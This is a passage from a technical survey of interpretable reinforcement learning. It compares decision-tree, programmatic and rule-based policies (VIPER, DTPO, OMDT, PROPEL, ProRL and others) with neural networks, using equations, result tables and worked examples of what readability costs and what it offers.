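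The experiments used three learning algorithms. One task was a 50-unit road with three lanes. The first lane earned 10% less than the other two, which had potholes that each deducted 5 points. The maximum return was 50. VIPER's trees earned about 46.3. The best of the three algorithms, which estimates Q-values from similar past cases, earned 49.2 with trees about ten levels deep. With limited depth, the new method's trees kept to the safe lane, while VIPER still imitated a teacher that dodged potholes, and its trees hit them. In a task about making items in the right order, both methods earned the maximum return, but the best version of the new method had an average tree depth of 3.9, compared with 5.7 to 6 for VIPER.

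Results were weaker with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that trains a policy, the *actor*, with the help of a critic. On the pothole road, the PPO version earned 45.4 with an average depth of 1.04. Always driving in the safe lane earns about 45, so this version had learned little else.

*Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) reports a similar failure on easier problems. Actor-critic methods did not find the best trees even for simple classification tasks. To check whether approximation errors were responsible, the study uses a version of the problem small enough to calculate the Q-values and gradients exactly. It also limits the number of questions in a row, because a policy that never stops asking questions has no finite tree.

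One plausible cause of the trouble is that the agent is penalized as soon as it asks a question but benefits only later, if it acts differently depending on the answer. An agent that hasn't learned to do this loses reward by asking, so it learns to ask less and gets less practice at using the answers. On the XOR task, it would have to learn two levels of questions before either was worth the penalty.

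### Softening the tests

Another approach makes the tree smooth enough for gradients. A *soft tree* replaces each yes-or-no test with a probability of going right:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/\tau}}, \qquad z = w^\top x + b$$

The vector $x$ holds the features, $w$ and $b$ are adjustable numbers, and the *temperature* $\tau$ sets how gradual the test is. The tree follows every path at once and weights each leaf by the probability of reaching it. Small changes in $w$ and $b$ now change the output slightly, so ordinary policy-gradient training works. But *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes soft trees as less interpretable than ordinary ones, because each test may combine all the features and every leaf contributes to every decision.

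A soft tree becomes readable only once it is hardened so that each state follows a single path. Silva and colleagues trained soft trees for reinforcement learning in 2020 and hardened them afterwards. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) write that hardening usually causes a significant drop in performance. They had left Silva's trees out of the analysis of their 2023 experiments because the trees did no better than a random policy. Vos and Verwer were testing a rival team's method, so their result may understate what careful tuning could achieve.

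The loss from hardening comes from states near a threshold. With $z = 0.1$ and a temperature of 1, the tree sends 52% of the weight right and 48% left. Training tunes the leaves for that mix, and hardening then sends all of it right. At a temperature of 0.01, more than 99.99% of the weight already goes right, so hardening changes almost nothing.

Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, measured the effect of hardening on a classification problem with four classes. At a fixed temperature of 1, hardening reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.1%. At a fixed temperature of 0.01, it reduced accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, but the soft tree reached just 77.6% before hardening because such steep tests are hard to train. Gradually lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 during training gave 91.9% accuracy before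 hardening and 91.8% after.

They then applied the method to the upkeep of steel bridge girders. The state gives the proportions of steel in four conditions, from best to worst. Each year the agent chooses between doing nothing, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation and replacement, at costs from 0 to 2,000 units, and also pays for the risk of failure. They trained a soft tree with 1,023 tests, using a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. After hardening and pruning, one test and two leaves remained. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ as the proportions in the best and second-best conditions, the policy is to repair if

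$$5.72\,s_1 - 0.663\,s_2 - 3.88 \le 0$$

and to carry out maintenance otherwise. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, this rule had an average lifetime cost of 1,594 units, compared with 1,577 for the soft tree and 1,541 for a neural network. That is about 3.5% more than the network, with costs in individual episodes varying by about 700 units either side of the average.

Even a single test can be easy to misread when it combines two features. Because $s_2$ has a small weight, the rule amounts to repairing whenever less than about 70% of the steel is in the best condition. Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance may be enough when the best condition is more common than the second-best, but the rule still requires a repair when 50% of the steel is in the best condition and 30% is in the second-best.

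The policy was easy to change because the rule was short. They added by hand a test that orders rehabilitation when more than 10% of the steel is in the worst condition, and the average cost fell from 1,591 to 1,561 in a new set of episodes. These results come from a simulator with assumed costs and repair effects, and from a task where one test was nearly enough.

### Using gradients without softening the tree

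Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), which Vos and Verwer introduced in 2024, applies the gradient to the tree's outputs and leaves the tests to an ordinary tree-fitting algorithm. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps.
2. Estimate the *advantage* of each action taken, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. A neural network that predicts the value of each state supplies the expectation.
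3. For each recorded state, calculate how the action probabilities should change to increase the return, and write down the adjusted probabilities as targets.
4. Fit a completely new tree to the targets, and keep it if it improves the training objective.

Suppose a single-leaf tree balances a pole by moving left or right at random. If moving left worked well when the pole leaned left, the targets for those states might rise to 70% left, while the targets for the other states fall to 30% left. The fitting algorithm can then separate the two groups with a test on the pole's angle. After training, each leaf always takes its most probable action. The finished policy does not use the value network.

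Refitting lets DTPO replace a bad early test, which Conservative Q-Improvement cannot do. But DTPO fits each new tree only to the latest batch, so each batch has to be large enough to preserve what the previous tree had learned.

Vos and Verwer compared trees of up to 16 leaves with neural networks on 17 tasks. These are the average returns on seven of them:

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | Deep Q-network | PPO network |
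| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Cart-pole, starting with the pole down | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| XOR | 997 | 1,000 | 997 | 488 |

VIPER copied the deep Q-network, so it failed where that network failed, as on the tiger problem. DTPO tended to do well where PPO did, which makes sense because their objectives are similar. Both kinds of tree nearly solved XOR, although both rely on an algorithm that picks one test at a time. A tree with 16 leaves can probably include a few unhelpful tests and still do well, whereas VIPER's earlier score of 0.34 came from trees with at most eight leaves.

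On a single processor core, DTPO took 0.6 to 2.2 hours per task and PPO took 1.2 to 1.6 hours. VIPER took 3.9 to 8 hours, most of it for training its teacher. Vos and Verwer had not optimised their code and expected the slower methods to benefit most from further work.

SYMPOL, from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), adjusts a tree's tests by gradient but keeps the tree hard, so each test uses one feature and gives a definite yes or no. It relies on GradTree, an earlier method for training classification trees. To calculate the gradient, it replaces the yes-or-no step with a smooth function and uses that function's slope. The gradient is therefore only approximate, but people read the same tree that earned the reward in training, so no performance is lost in a final hardening step. SYMPOL fits into PPO without changes to the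 surrounding algorithm, though it needs several adjustments to learn efficiently.

### Searching for the best tree of a given size

None of these methods can show whether a better tree of the same size exists. Vos and Verwer's 2023 method, Optimal MDP Decision Trees (OMDT), can sometimes prove that no better tree of that size exists. It requires a finite list of states and the exact probability of every transition, so it could not run directly on the highway simulator, where positions and velocities are continuous.

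The method describes a policy by how often it uses each action. Let $x_{s,a}$ be the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$, and let $p_0(s)$ be the probability of starting in $s$. The best policy without any size limit solves

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a} R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} T(s \mid s',a)\, x_{s',a}$$

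The constraint requires the agent to leave each state as often as it starts there or arrives there. If the car starts behind the lorry and swerves, the frequency of swerving is 1 and the frequency of driving on the clear road is $0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 9$. The objective is $-3 \times 1 + 1 \times 9 = 6$, the same as the Q-value found earlier. If the car always stays behind the lorry, the frequency of staying is 10 and the objective is $0.4 \times 10 = 4$.

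Further constraints allow only policies that a tree of the chosen size can express. Each node must select exactly one test from a list of all possible tests. The selected tests determine which leaf each state reaches, and each leaf must select one action. If $\pi_{s,a}$ is 1 when the tree takes action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, the link to the frequencies is

$$x_{s,a} \le \frac{\pi_{s,a}}{1-\gamma}$$

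The limit forces the frequency to zero when the tree does not take the action. It has no effect when the tree does, because the discounted steps of an episode add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

A general-purpose solver then searches by *branch and bound*. It divides the possible trees into groups, calculates an upper bound on the return within each group, and discards any group whose bound is below the return of the best tree found so far. When no remaining group could contain a better tree, the best one found is provably optimal. The solver considers all the tests together, so XOR is not especially hard for it. XOR took 50 seconds.

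Vos and Verwer tried trees with up to seven tests on 13 problems with 16 to 2,424 states. They compared the trees with the exact optimal policy of any size, which is a stricter standard than a trained network. The trees came close to it on eight problems. On seven problems, the solver proved within two hours that its tree was the best of its size, taking from 2 seconds for a 16-state problem to 42 minutes for one with 100 actions. OMDT scored higher than VIPER on eight problems and equalled it on three. On noughts and crosses, the largest problem, OMDT scored only 0.43 in two hours, while VIPER scored 0.80 in under a minute.

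On the 12×12 frozen lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, VIPER scored 0.19 and OMDT scored 0.68. VIPER did worse because it imitated a teacher that often crossed the right-hand side of the lake. It used some of its eight leaves to copy what the teacher did there, but its small tree could not follow the teacher's route and never reached that side. This left too few leaves to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT used its leaves on the part of the lake that its own policy visited. Training on reward doesn't guarantee this advantage, since DTPO did much worse than VIPER on the same map with 16 leaves.

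*SPOT* speeds up the search by breaking it into rounds. Each round calculates the value of every state under the current tree and holds those values fixed, which gives a known Q-value for every state and action. The solver then searches for the tree whose actions have the highest total Q-value. Fixing the values makes this total a simple sum over states, so the solver only has to branch on the tests and leaf actions, and it can divide the work between processors. On a model of a network protocol with 4,093 states, one such search took 16 seconds on ten cores, compared with 11,528 seconds for the general-purpose solver.

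This method has a weaker guarantee. Its Q-values assume that the old tree will make all later decisions, as with the car that stays behind the lorry once and then swerves, but the new tree will make them. Because many states share a leaf, a change that helps some states can harm others. A round can therefore find the tree that scores best on these Q-values and still lower the return, so the algorithm keeps the best tree from all rounds. The proof that it eventually reaches the best policy assumes that a tree of the permitted size can express the best policy of any size, so it does not apply when a small tree has to use a different strategy.

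In one-hour runs on nine problems with up to 7,958 states, *SPOT* scored higher than OMDT on five problems when trees had three levels of tests and on seven when they had four. Most of the differences at three levels were small. The largest was on the 4,093-state protocol, where *SPOT* scored 0.64 when started with a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, compared with 0.05 for OMDT alone and −0.01 for *SPOT* alone. Some of the large percentage gains mean little, such as a 506% improvement from 0.0005 to 0.0029, because both scores are practically those of a random policy. OMDT's scores also differ from those that Vos and Verwer reported. On noughts and crosses, it scored −1.01 after an hour in these runs and 0.43 after two hours in their study, so the results are not directly comparable.

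## Can a policy be written as a program, a formula or a set of rules?

A decision tree compares its inputs with thresholds and then looks up an action, but it cannot calculate one. To steer a car, a tree needs a separate leaf for every amount of steering, and it can detect that the engine is slowing down only if the change in engine speed is supplied as an extra input. A program can calculate both the amount of steering and the change in engine speed with a line of arithmetic. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) developed a method for learning *programmatic policies*, policies written in a small programming language with conditions and arithmetic. They tested it mainly on TORCS, a car-racing simulator.

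### A language and a sketch

The program receives the history of each sensor's readings. Apart from arithmetic and if-then-else conditions, the language has two main operations. *Peek* picks out one reading, such as the latest, and *fold* combines several, for example by adding up the last five.

This language allows a vast number of programs, and very few of them can drive. The designer therefore also supplies a *sketch*, a grammar that fixes the general shape of the program and leaves gaps for the search to fill. The TORCS sketch allows PID controllers (proportional-integral-derivative controllers, a standard engineering device for holding a measurement near a target) and conditions for switching between them. If $x_t$ is the latest reading and $e_t$ is the target minus $x_t$, the controller's output is

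$$c_1 e_t + c_2 \sum_{i=0}^{4} e_{t-i} + c_3\,(x_{t-1} - x_t)$$

The $c_1$ term responds to the present error, the $c_2$ term responds to errors that have lasted over the past five readings, and the $c_3$ term resists change. The search has to find the coefficients, the switching conditions and the sensors they use.

### Searching near a neural driver

A small change to a program can alter its return abruptly, which makes it hard to search by return alone. The method, neurally directed program search (NDPS), therefore uses a trained network as a guide:

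1. Train a neural network to drive, let it complete a lap, and record its sensor readings and actions.
2. Generate a pool of programs that act much as the network does on these readings. Run them all in the simulator and start from the one with the highest reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program. Add the readings it encounters to the collection, each with the action the network would have taken.
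4. List programs with a similar structure to the current one, giving priority to short ones. Tune the numbers in each with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next values to try. Keep the program whose actions are closest to the network's over the whole collection.
5. Measure the new program's reward. Repeat from step 3 until the reward stops improving.

Like DAgger, step 3, *input augmentation*, queries the oracle on states that the student reaches. Without this step, twelve hours of search found no program that could complete a lap on either of two tracks. The search also failed on both tracks without the sketch. Without the network, it found a program for the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, but that program took 2 minutes 7 seconds per lap, compared with 1 minute 2 seconds for the full method's program.

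### Reading the program

On the harder track, Aalborg, NDPS found this program for the accelerator (in simplified notation):

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then 3.97 * (0.44 - RPM) + 0.01 * (sum of last five values of 0.44 - RPM)
     + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM)
else 3.97 * (0.40 - RPM) + 0.01 * (sum of last five values of 0.40 - RPM)
     + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's position across the track, with 0 at the centre line and 1 or −1 at the edges. RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The first line checks whether the car is almost exactly on the centre line. If it is, the target engine speed is 0.44. Otherwise, it is 0.40. The two branches differ only in this target.

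If the car is off the centre line and its engine speed has held steady at 0.38, the output is $3.97 \times 0.02$ plus a tiny amount from the sum, or about 0.08, so the car accelerates gently. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.37 to 0.38, the last term subtracts 0.49 and the output is about −0.41. The program eases off even though the engine is still below its target, because it acts mainly to prevent sudden changes.

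The steering policy from the same track is a single formula without conditions. With $p_t$ as TrackPos, it is

$$\text{steering} = -0.97\,p_t - 0.05\sum_{i=0}^{4} p_{t-i} + 49.98\,(p_{t-1} - p_t)$$

The car has 29 sensors, but these two policies use only TrackPos and RPM. A reader can therefore tell from the policies, but not from lap times alone, that the driver has no information about the road ahead. It cannot slow down for a bend until the bend has pushed it off the centre line, so it has to keep to a speed that is safe in bends. This probably explains much of why the program is slower than the neural driver. The program took 61.6 seconds per lap on CG-Speedway-1, compared with 54.3 for the neural driver, and 158.9 seconds on Aalborg, compared with 109.7.

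Ignoring the road ahead may also have helped the program on unfamiliar tracks, because it had fewer details of the training track to rely on. When Verma and colleagues tested both kinds of driver on four new tracks, the programs finished all four, while the neural drivers crashed on each after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. The programs also steered more smoothly, and they were short enough for a solver to prove limits on how abruptly their actions could change. The network was too large for the verification tools of the time.

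The sketch also allows more freedom than these programs use. When the search excluded conditions, the lap time stayed at 61.6 seconds on CG-Speedway-1 and rose by about six seconds, to 165.1, on Aalborg. *Symbolic regression* instead searches for formulas without a fixed template, combining inputs through operations such as multiplication, division and logarithms. It can find relationships that a PID controller cannot express, but a formula with several nested operations can be as hard to follow as a deep tree.

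### Improving the network and the program together

NDPS imitates a fixed network, so a poor network will lead it astray, and a short program may be unable to copy even a good one. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PROPEL, an algorithm that keeps the network close to something a program can express. It starts with a program $\pi$ and alternates between two steps:

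1. **Update.** Keep the program fixed and train a network $f$ to correct it. The agent takes the combined action $h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$, where $\lambda$ is a small number that limits the correction. Only the network's weights change, so ordinary gradient methods work.
2. **Project.** Search for a program that imitates $h$, and use it as the new $\pi$.

For example, the program might steer by 0.10 in a bend, and the network might learn that adding 0.03 gets the car round faster. The next program then has to steer as close to 0.13 there as its form allows, without losing accuracy elsewhere.

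The analysis compares the programs from $T$ rounds with $\pi^*$, the best program in the language. If $J$ is the expected cost of a program and $\bar J_T$ is the average of $J$ over the $T$ programs, then for some constant $C$

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar J_T] \le J(\pi^*) + C\left(\beta + \sigma\sqrt{\epsilon + 1/T}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the random variation in the gradient estimates, $\beta$ is their systematic error, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the projection step. Extra rounds reduce only $1/T$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.04, the square root cannot fall below 0.2, however long the algorithm runs. The projection errors do not build up from round to round.

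Like DAgger's guarantee, this bound assumes convexity, which here means that averaging two policies' actions never gives a higher loss than the average of their separate losses. Driving can easily violate this assumption, because swerving left and swerving right may both avoid a lorry, while averaging the two means driving straight into it. The bound also covers the average program over all rounds, whereas PROPEL returns the last one.

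The experiments used five TORCS tracks and 25 random seeds. The table gives median lap times in seconds, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. A dash means more than half the runs crashed.

| Track | Neural driver | NDPS program | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-Track | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 78 (4%) |
| E-Road | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 79 (4%) |
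| Aalborg | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 110 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | – (68%) | – (68%) | 125 (16%) | 119 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | – (92%) | – (92%) | 257 (16%) | 236 (36%) |

NDPS programs crashed exactly as often as the neural driver on every track. In 2018, they had looked much safer than their networks, but that comparison used programs that could already complete their training tracks. NDPS creates programs by imitating a trained network, so it has no useful example to follow when that network cannot drive.

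PROPEL crashed far less, partly because it started from a simple hand-written controller. That controller never crashed, although it took 313 seconds to complete a lap of G-Track. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from neural drivers instead, the resulting agents failed on several tracks.

The transfer results were also more modest than in 2018. Of the 20 possible pairings of a training track with a different test track, PROPEL's programs finished at least half the runs in ten, and the neural driver did so in two. Eight of PROPEL's ten successes were on G-Track and E-Road, where crashes in training were rarest.

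### Programs that choose between known rules

A program can also be readable because its actions are procedures that people already use. In job shop scheduling, the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Each job is a series of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a known time. Factories often use simple dispatching rules, such as "shortest operation first", to choose what to process next.

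Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, trained programs to choose between five such rules at each step. Their system, ProRL, has no neural oracle. It starts with a random program and creates ten variants by replacing parts of it at random. It then tunes the numbers in each variant with Bayesian optimization, keeps whichever program finishes the jobs soonest, and repeats the process. One of the resulting programs was:

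```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0
then choose the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0
then choose the job with the fewest operations remaining
else choose the job with the shortest next operation
```

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure inequality in machine loads, in the work remaining on each job and in the lengths of the remaining operations. Each is the difference between the largest and smallest value, divided by the largest.

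If all five features are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program chooses the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.9 because a few operations are much longer than the rest, the first sum falls to −0.50 and the second is 0.60, so the program chooses the job with the fewest operations remaining. A factory operator could check this with a calculator and see that the spread in operation lengths changed the decision. It is harder to say in general when the program uses each rule, because every test depends on all five features.

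The table shows how much longer on average the schedules took than the best known ones, for three problem sizes. The fixed-rule column uses whichever dispatching rule did best on each problem. The neural network chose between the same five rules and used the same features as ProRL. CP-SAT, a conventional optimisation program, had an hour to solve each problem.

| Jobs × machines | Best fixed rule | Neural network | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes | CP-SAT |
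| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 11.9% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

ProRL beat the network on all three. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which arrives only when the last job is finished, so the network struggles to learn how much each earlier choice contributed, whereas ProRL only compares whole schedules. However, ProRL trained a new program for each problem and scored it on that same problem, so the results show that a readable program can express a good schedule, but not that a program trained on one day's jobs would work on the next day's.

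The programs had a maximum depth of four. A full program of that depth has 15 tests, each with six numbers, which is already a lot to read. To justify a small limit, Hu and colleagues prove that the best program of depth $d$ satisfies

$$|V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s)| \le \frac{L_V + L_Q}{1-\gamma}\,c^d$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the best possible policy, and $L_V$ and $L_Q$ limit how quickly values change between similar states. The number $c$, which is below 1, says how much each test shrinks the region of states that a reader still has to consider. The bound falls exponentially with depth, but the proof needs each test to reduce the longest distance across the region. With five features between 0 and 1, the first test can reduce that distance by only about a tenth. So $c$ is at least 0.89, and four levels of tests leave at least 64% of the original bound. The limit of four is therefore better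 supported by the experiments than by the theorem. "Best possible" also means the best way of choosing between the five rules, which may be much worse than the best schedule.

A language model can write a program of this length from a description of the task, and the program would need the same performance tests as one found by search. Hu and colleagues instead gave ChatGPT-4.1 the program above, with definitions of all its features, and asked it to explain the program in plain English. In its list of influences, the model correctly stated that a large spread in operation lengths counts against the first rule, but in its summary it wrote that the program uses this rule when "resources are balanced". If "resources" means machines, this is backwards, because LD has a positive coefficient and rises as machine loads become less equal. The feature's official name, "machine load balance", makes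 this mistake easy to make. Hu and colleagues suggest checking that such explanations match the signs of the coefficients, and they leave studies with human readers to future work.

### Rules about objects

Trees and formulas usually have a fixed list of inputs, so a tree for driving among fifteen vehicles needs separate tests for each one. A logic rule can refer to any vehicle, as in "slow down if some vehicle is crossing and is less than 20 metres away".

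*Inductive logic programming* searches for a short set of such rules that fits recorded examples. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) used it to describe trained neural policies. A person first defines terms such as "a goal lies in this direction at this distance". Software translates each recorded state and action into these terms, and a solver looks for the shortest rules that produce the recorded actions.

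One task had two robots fetching shelves in a simulated warehouse. The solver produced this rule for one of them:

```
right :- V1 >= 1; goal(east, V1); ego(g).
```

It means "turn right if a goal is at least one cell to the east and you are carrying a requested shelf". The symbol `:-` means "if", V1 is the distance, and `ego(g)` describes what the robot is carrying.

The rule is easy to understand, but the rules as a whole described the robots poorly. Veronese and colleagues measured the *activation rate*, the share of the robot's actions that the rules also gave in the same situations. It rose from about 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%, so the rules did not account for most of what the robots did. The activation rate can also overstate how well the rules fit, because it leaves out cases where a rule gives an action that the robot did not take. For example, a rule that gave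 "turn right" in every situation would score 100% for that action.

The rate rose mainly for loading shelves and hardly changed for movement. Veronese and colleagues point out that a robot can replace one right turn with three left turns, so its movements follow less consistent patterns. When they applied the rules to robots in larger warehouses, the match for movement fell further, while the match for loading stayed high. They also altered the facts given to the rules. Changing what the robot was carrying or where the requested shelves were reduced the match most, while changing the other robot's position affected it least.

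These rules only described the robots, whereas the TORCS and scheduling programs made the decisions themselves.

### Are the inputs readable too?

All these methods depend on inputs that mean something to people, unlike the brightness of a single pixel. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their 2018 experiments used only symbolic inputs, such as engine speed, and left images to future work.

A program can mislead readers even when its inputs are named. One of the 2018 programs drives the weak car in MountainCar. As published, it takes action 0 if the car's position is below 0.2498 and its velocity is above 0.0035, and otherwise takes action 2. In the simulator's standard numbering, action 0 pushes left and action 2 pushes right. The program would therefore push left whenever the car was moving right at more than a very low speed, and the car would never get out of the valley. Yet the reported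 score, −108, is good enough to count as solving the task. Either the numbering or one of the inequality signs must differ from the version that Verma and colleagues tested. The program is short enough for a reader to find this error, but only if they know what the numbers stand for.

The warehouse rules have a similar problem. "Turn right if the goal is to the east" makes sense only if "east" means the robot's right-hand side, because the vocabulary has no term for the direction the robot is facing. Under another rule, the robot loads when a requested shelf is at distance 0 to both the east and the south, which presumably means the robot's own cell, but Veronese and colleagues describe a robot one cell below the shelf in their commentary.

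Hand-made features also determine what information a policy can use. In ProRL, AM is 0.5 whenever five of ten machines are free, whichever five they are. If the most urgent job needs one particular machine, AM doesn't indicate whether that machine is free. The program's explanation will be accurate but will leave out a fact the operator may consider decisive.

For agents that work from images, systems such as SCoBots use an object detector to supply named inputs, such as the position of a ball or another car. The policy is then readable only from the detector's output onwards. A reader can see how a detection error affects the action but can't see that an error occurred, as with the detector that fired on shadows.

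The steering formula shows how large the effect can be. Its last term multiplies changes in position by almost 50. If a detector placed the car 0.01 too far to one side for a single step, an error of half a percent of the track's width, the steering would jump by about 0.51, where 1 is full lock. When the error disappeared at the next step, the steering would jump almost as far the other way. A reader could spot this weakness in advance and ask for a smaller coefficient or a steadier detector.

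Theoretical sensitivity does not always mean worse driving, though. Verma and colleagues randomly blocked the TrackPos and RPM sensors to test the effect of unreliable inputs. With a blocking probability of 50%, the program drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, and the neural driver drove 21 metres. At 90%, the distances were 200 and 17 metres.

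## What does a readable policy cost in performance, and what does it buy?

On the Aalborg track, the readable program from 2018 took 49 seconds longer per lap than the neural driver. In job shop scheduling, ProRL's programs produced shorter schedules than a neural network did. Results like these can support opposite views on whether people must give up performance to get a readable policy.

Restricting a policy to a small tree does not necessarily lower its performance. Small trees are only a fraction of all possible policies, so the best small tree cannot achieve a higher return than the best policy of any form, but it may achieve the same return.

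In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that when inputs are structured and have natural meanings, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that takes more than 130 inputs and is used in US courts. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led her team to correct errors in the data.

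Rudin's examples all concern prediction, where a mistake does not change the next case. A policy's mistakes affect the situations it faces next, as when the student driver drifts towards the verge. Her argument also depends on meaningful inputs, which are harder to supply for an agent that works from images.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposal that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Such a proof is rarely feasible for policies. Even OMDT's proofs cover only trees of a given size on small problems, not programs or formulas.

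### Limits of the form and limits of training

A policy can fall short because its form cannot express a good strategy, or because training fails to find the best policy that the form allows. Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the start of an episode. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy of any form, $\pi_F$ the best one in the interpretable function class $F$, and $\hat\pi$ the one that training produces. Then

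$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_F)\big] + \big[V(\pi_F) - V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

In the earlier chain of states, the best policy earned 30, "always right" earned 29.5 and "always left" earned nothing. If a student can express only the last two and training produces "always left", it scores 30 points below the best policy. The student's limited form accounts for only 0.5 of those points, and training accounts for the other 29.5.

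Published studies usually compare a readable policy with a trained network that is itself imperfect, so the readable policy can score higher. In one lunar-landing task, Ringer and Tokic copied a network that scored 149 into a tree that scored 233. They suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better.

Rudin points out that heuristic algorithms make it hard to tell the two kinds of loss apart. She also questions whether it is fair to conclude that interpretable models are less accurate by comparing CART, which dates from 1984, with a modern deep network. VIPER and many later methods still fit their trees with CART, so their results partly measure how good CART is.

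Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case where training clearly contributed to the performance gap. Their method, INTERPRETER, copies a network into a tree and writes it as a short Python program. In the Atari game Tennis, single programs of up to 64 nodes could not match the network. The network played differently at each end of the court, so they trained a separate 32-node program for each end and joined the two with a test that checks which end the player is at. The joined program, which amounts to a tree of about 65 nodes, beat the single 64-node program. A tree of nearly the same size could therefore express a better strategy than the one CART had found.

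What a tree can express also depends on its inputs. To return a ball, a player needs to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle. A tree can check this with one test on the difference between the two heights, but it needs many tests to approximate the same boundary if each test uses only one height. INTERPRETER therefore also allows tests on the difference between two features. On eight Atari games, trees limited to single-feature tests never came close to the networks' performance, while 64-node programs with difference tests matched or beat the networks on six. The 64-node programs also matched the networks on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but failed to control two others, Walker2d and Hopper.

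SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) showed the same dependence on inputs. These agents, from *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024), list the objects on the screen, calculate relations between them, such as distance and speed, and then choose an action. Removing the relations made tree policies worse on six of nine Atari games, but made neural policies noticeably worse on only one. Unlike a neural network, a tree cannot work out the distance between two objects from their positions.

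With the relations, the trees scored at least about as well as conventional deep agents on all nine games. This doesn't rule out a loss in performance from using trees, because Delfosse and colleagues had removed irrelevant inputs by hand, added extra rewards in some games, and read the objects' positions almost perfectly from the game's memory.

### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled trained networks from a public collection into about 40,000 smaller policies for 16 tasks. The policies belonged to 15 classes: linear policies, five sizes of ordinary tree, five sizes of *oblique* tree (whose tests can combine features), and four sizes of small neural network.

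| Tasks | Policies | Compared with the original networks | Best class by reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classic control, such as cart-pole (8) | 35,000 | Matched them almost always | Small neural networks |
| MuJoCo simulated robots (4) | 5,000 | Fell short on average | No overall winner named |
| Atari games with object positions as inputs (4) | 400 | Fell short on average | Trees |

The small networks may have had an advantage, since they were copying other networks. The Atari result rests on only 1% of the policies.

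To compare readability across classes, Kohler and colleagues translated every policy into plain Python, a step they call *unfolding*. This replaces calls to a software library with the individual calculations. One linear policy for MountainCar, for example, unfolds into three scores, where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity:

$$\text{left} = 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575$$

$$\text{no push} = -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63$$

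$$\text{right} = -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054$$

The car takes the action with the highest score. When the car is stationary at $x = -0.5$, the scores are 0.09 for left, −0.53 for no push and 0.44 for right, so it pushes right. If it is moving left at 0.01 instead, the scores are 0.40 for left and 0.35 for right, so it pushes left. The policy mostly pushes the car in the direction it is moving, which builds up speed for the hill.

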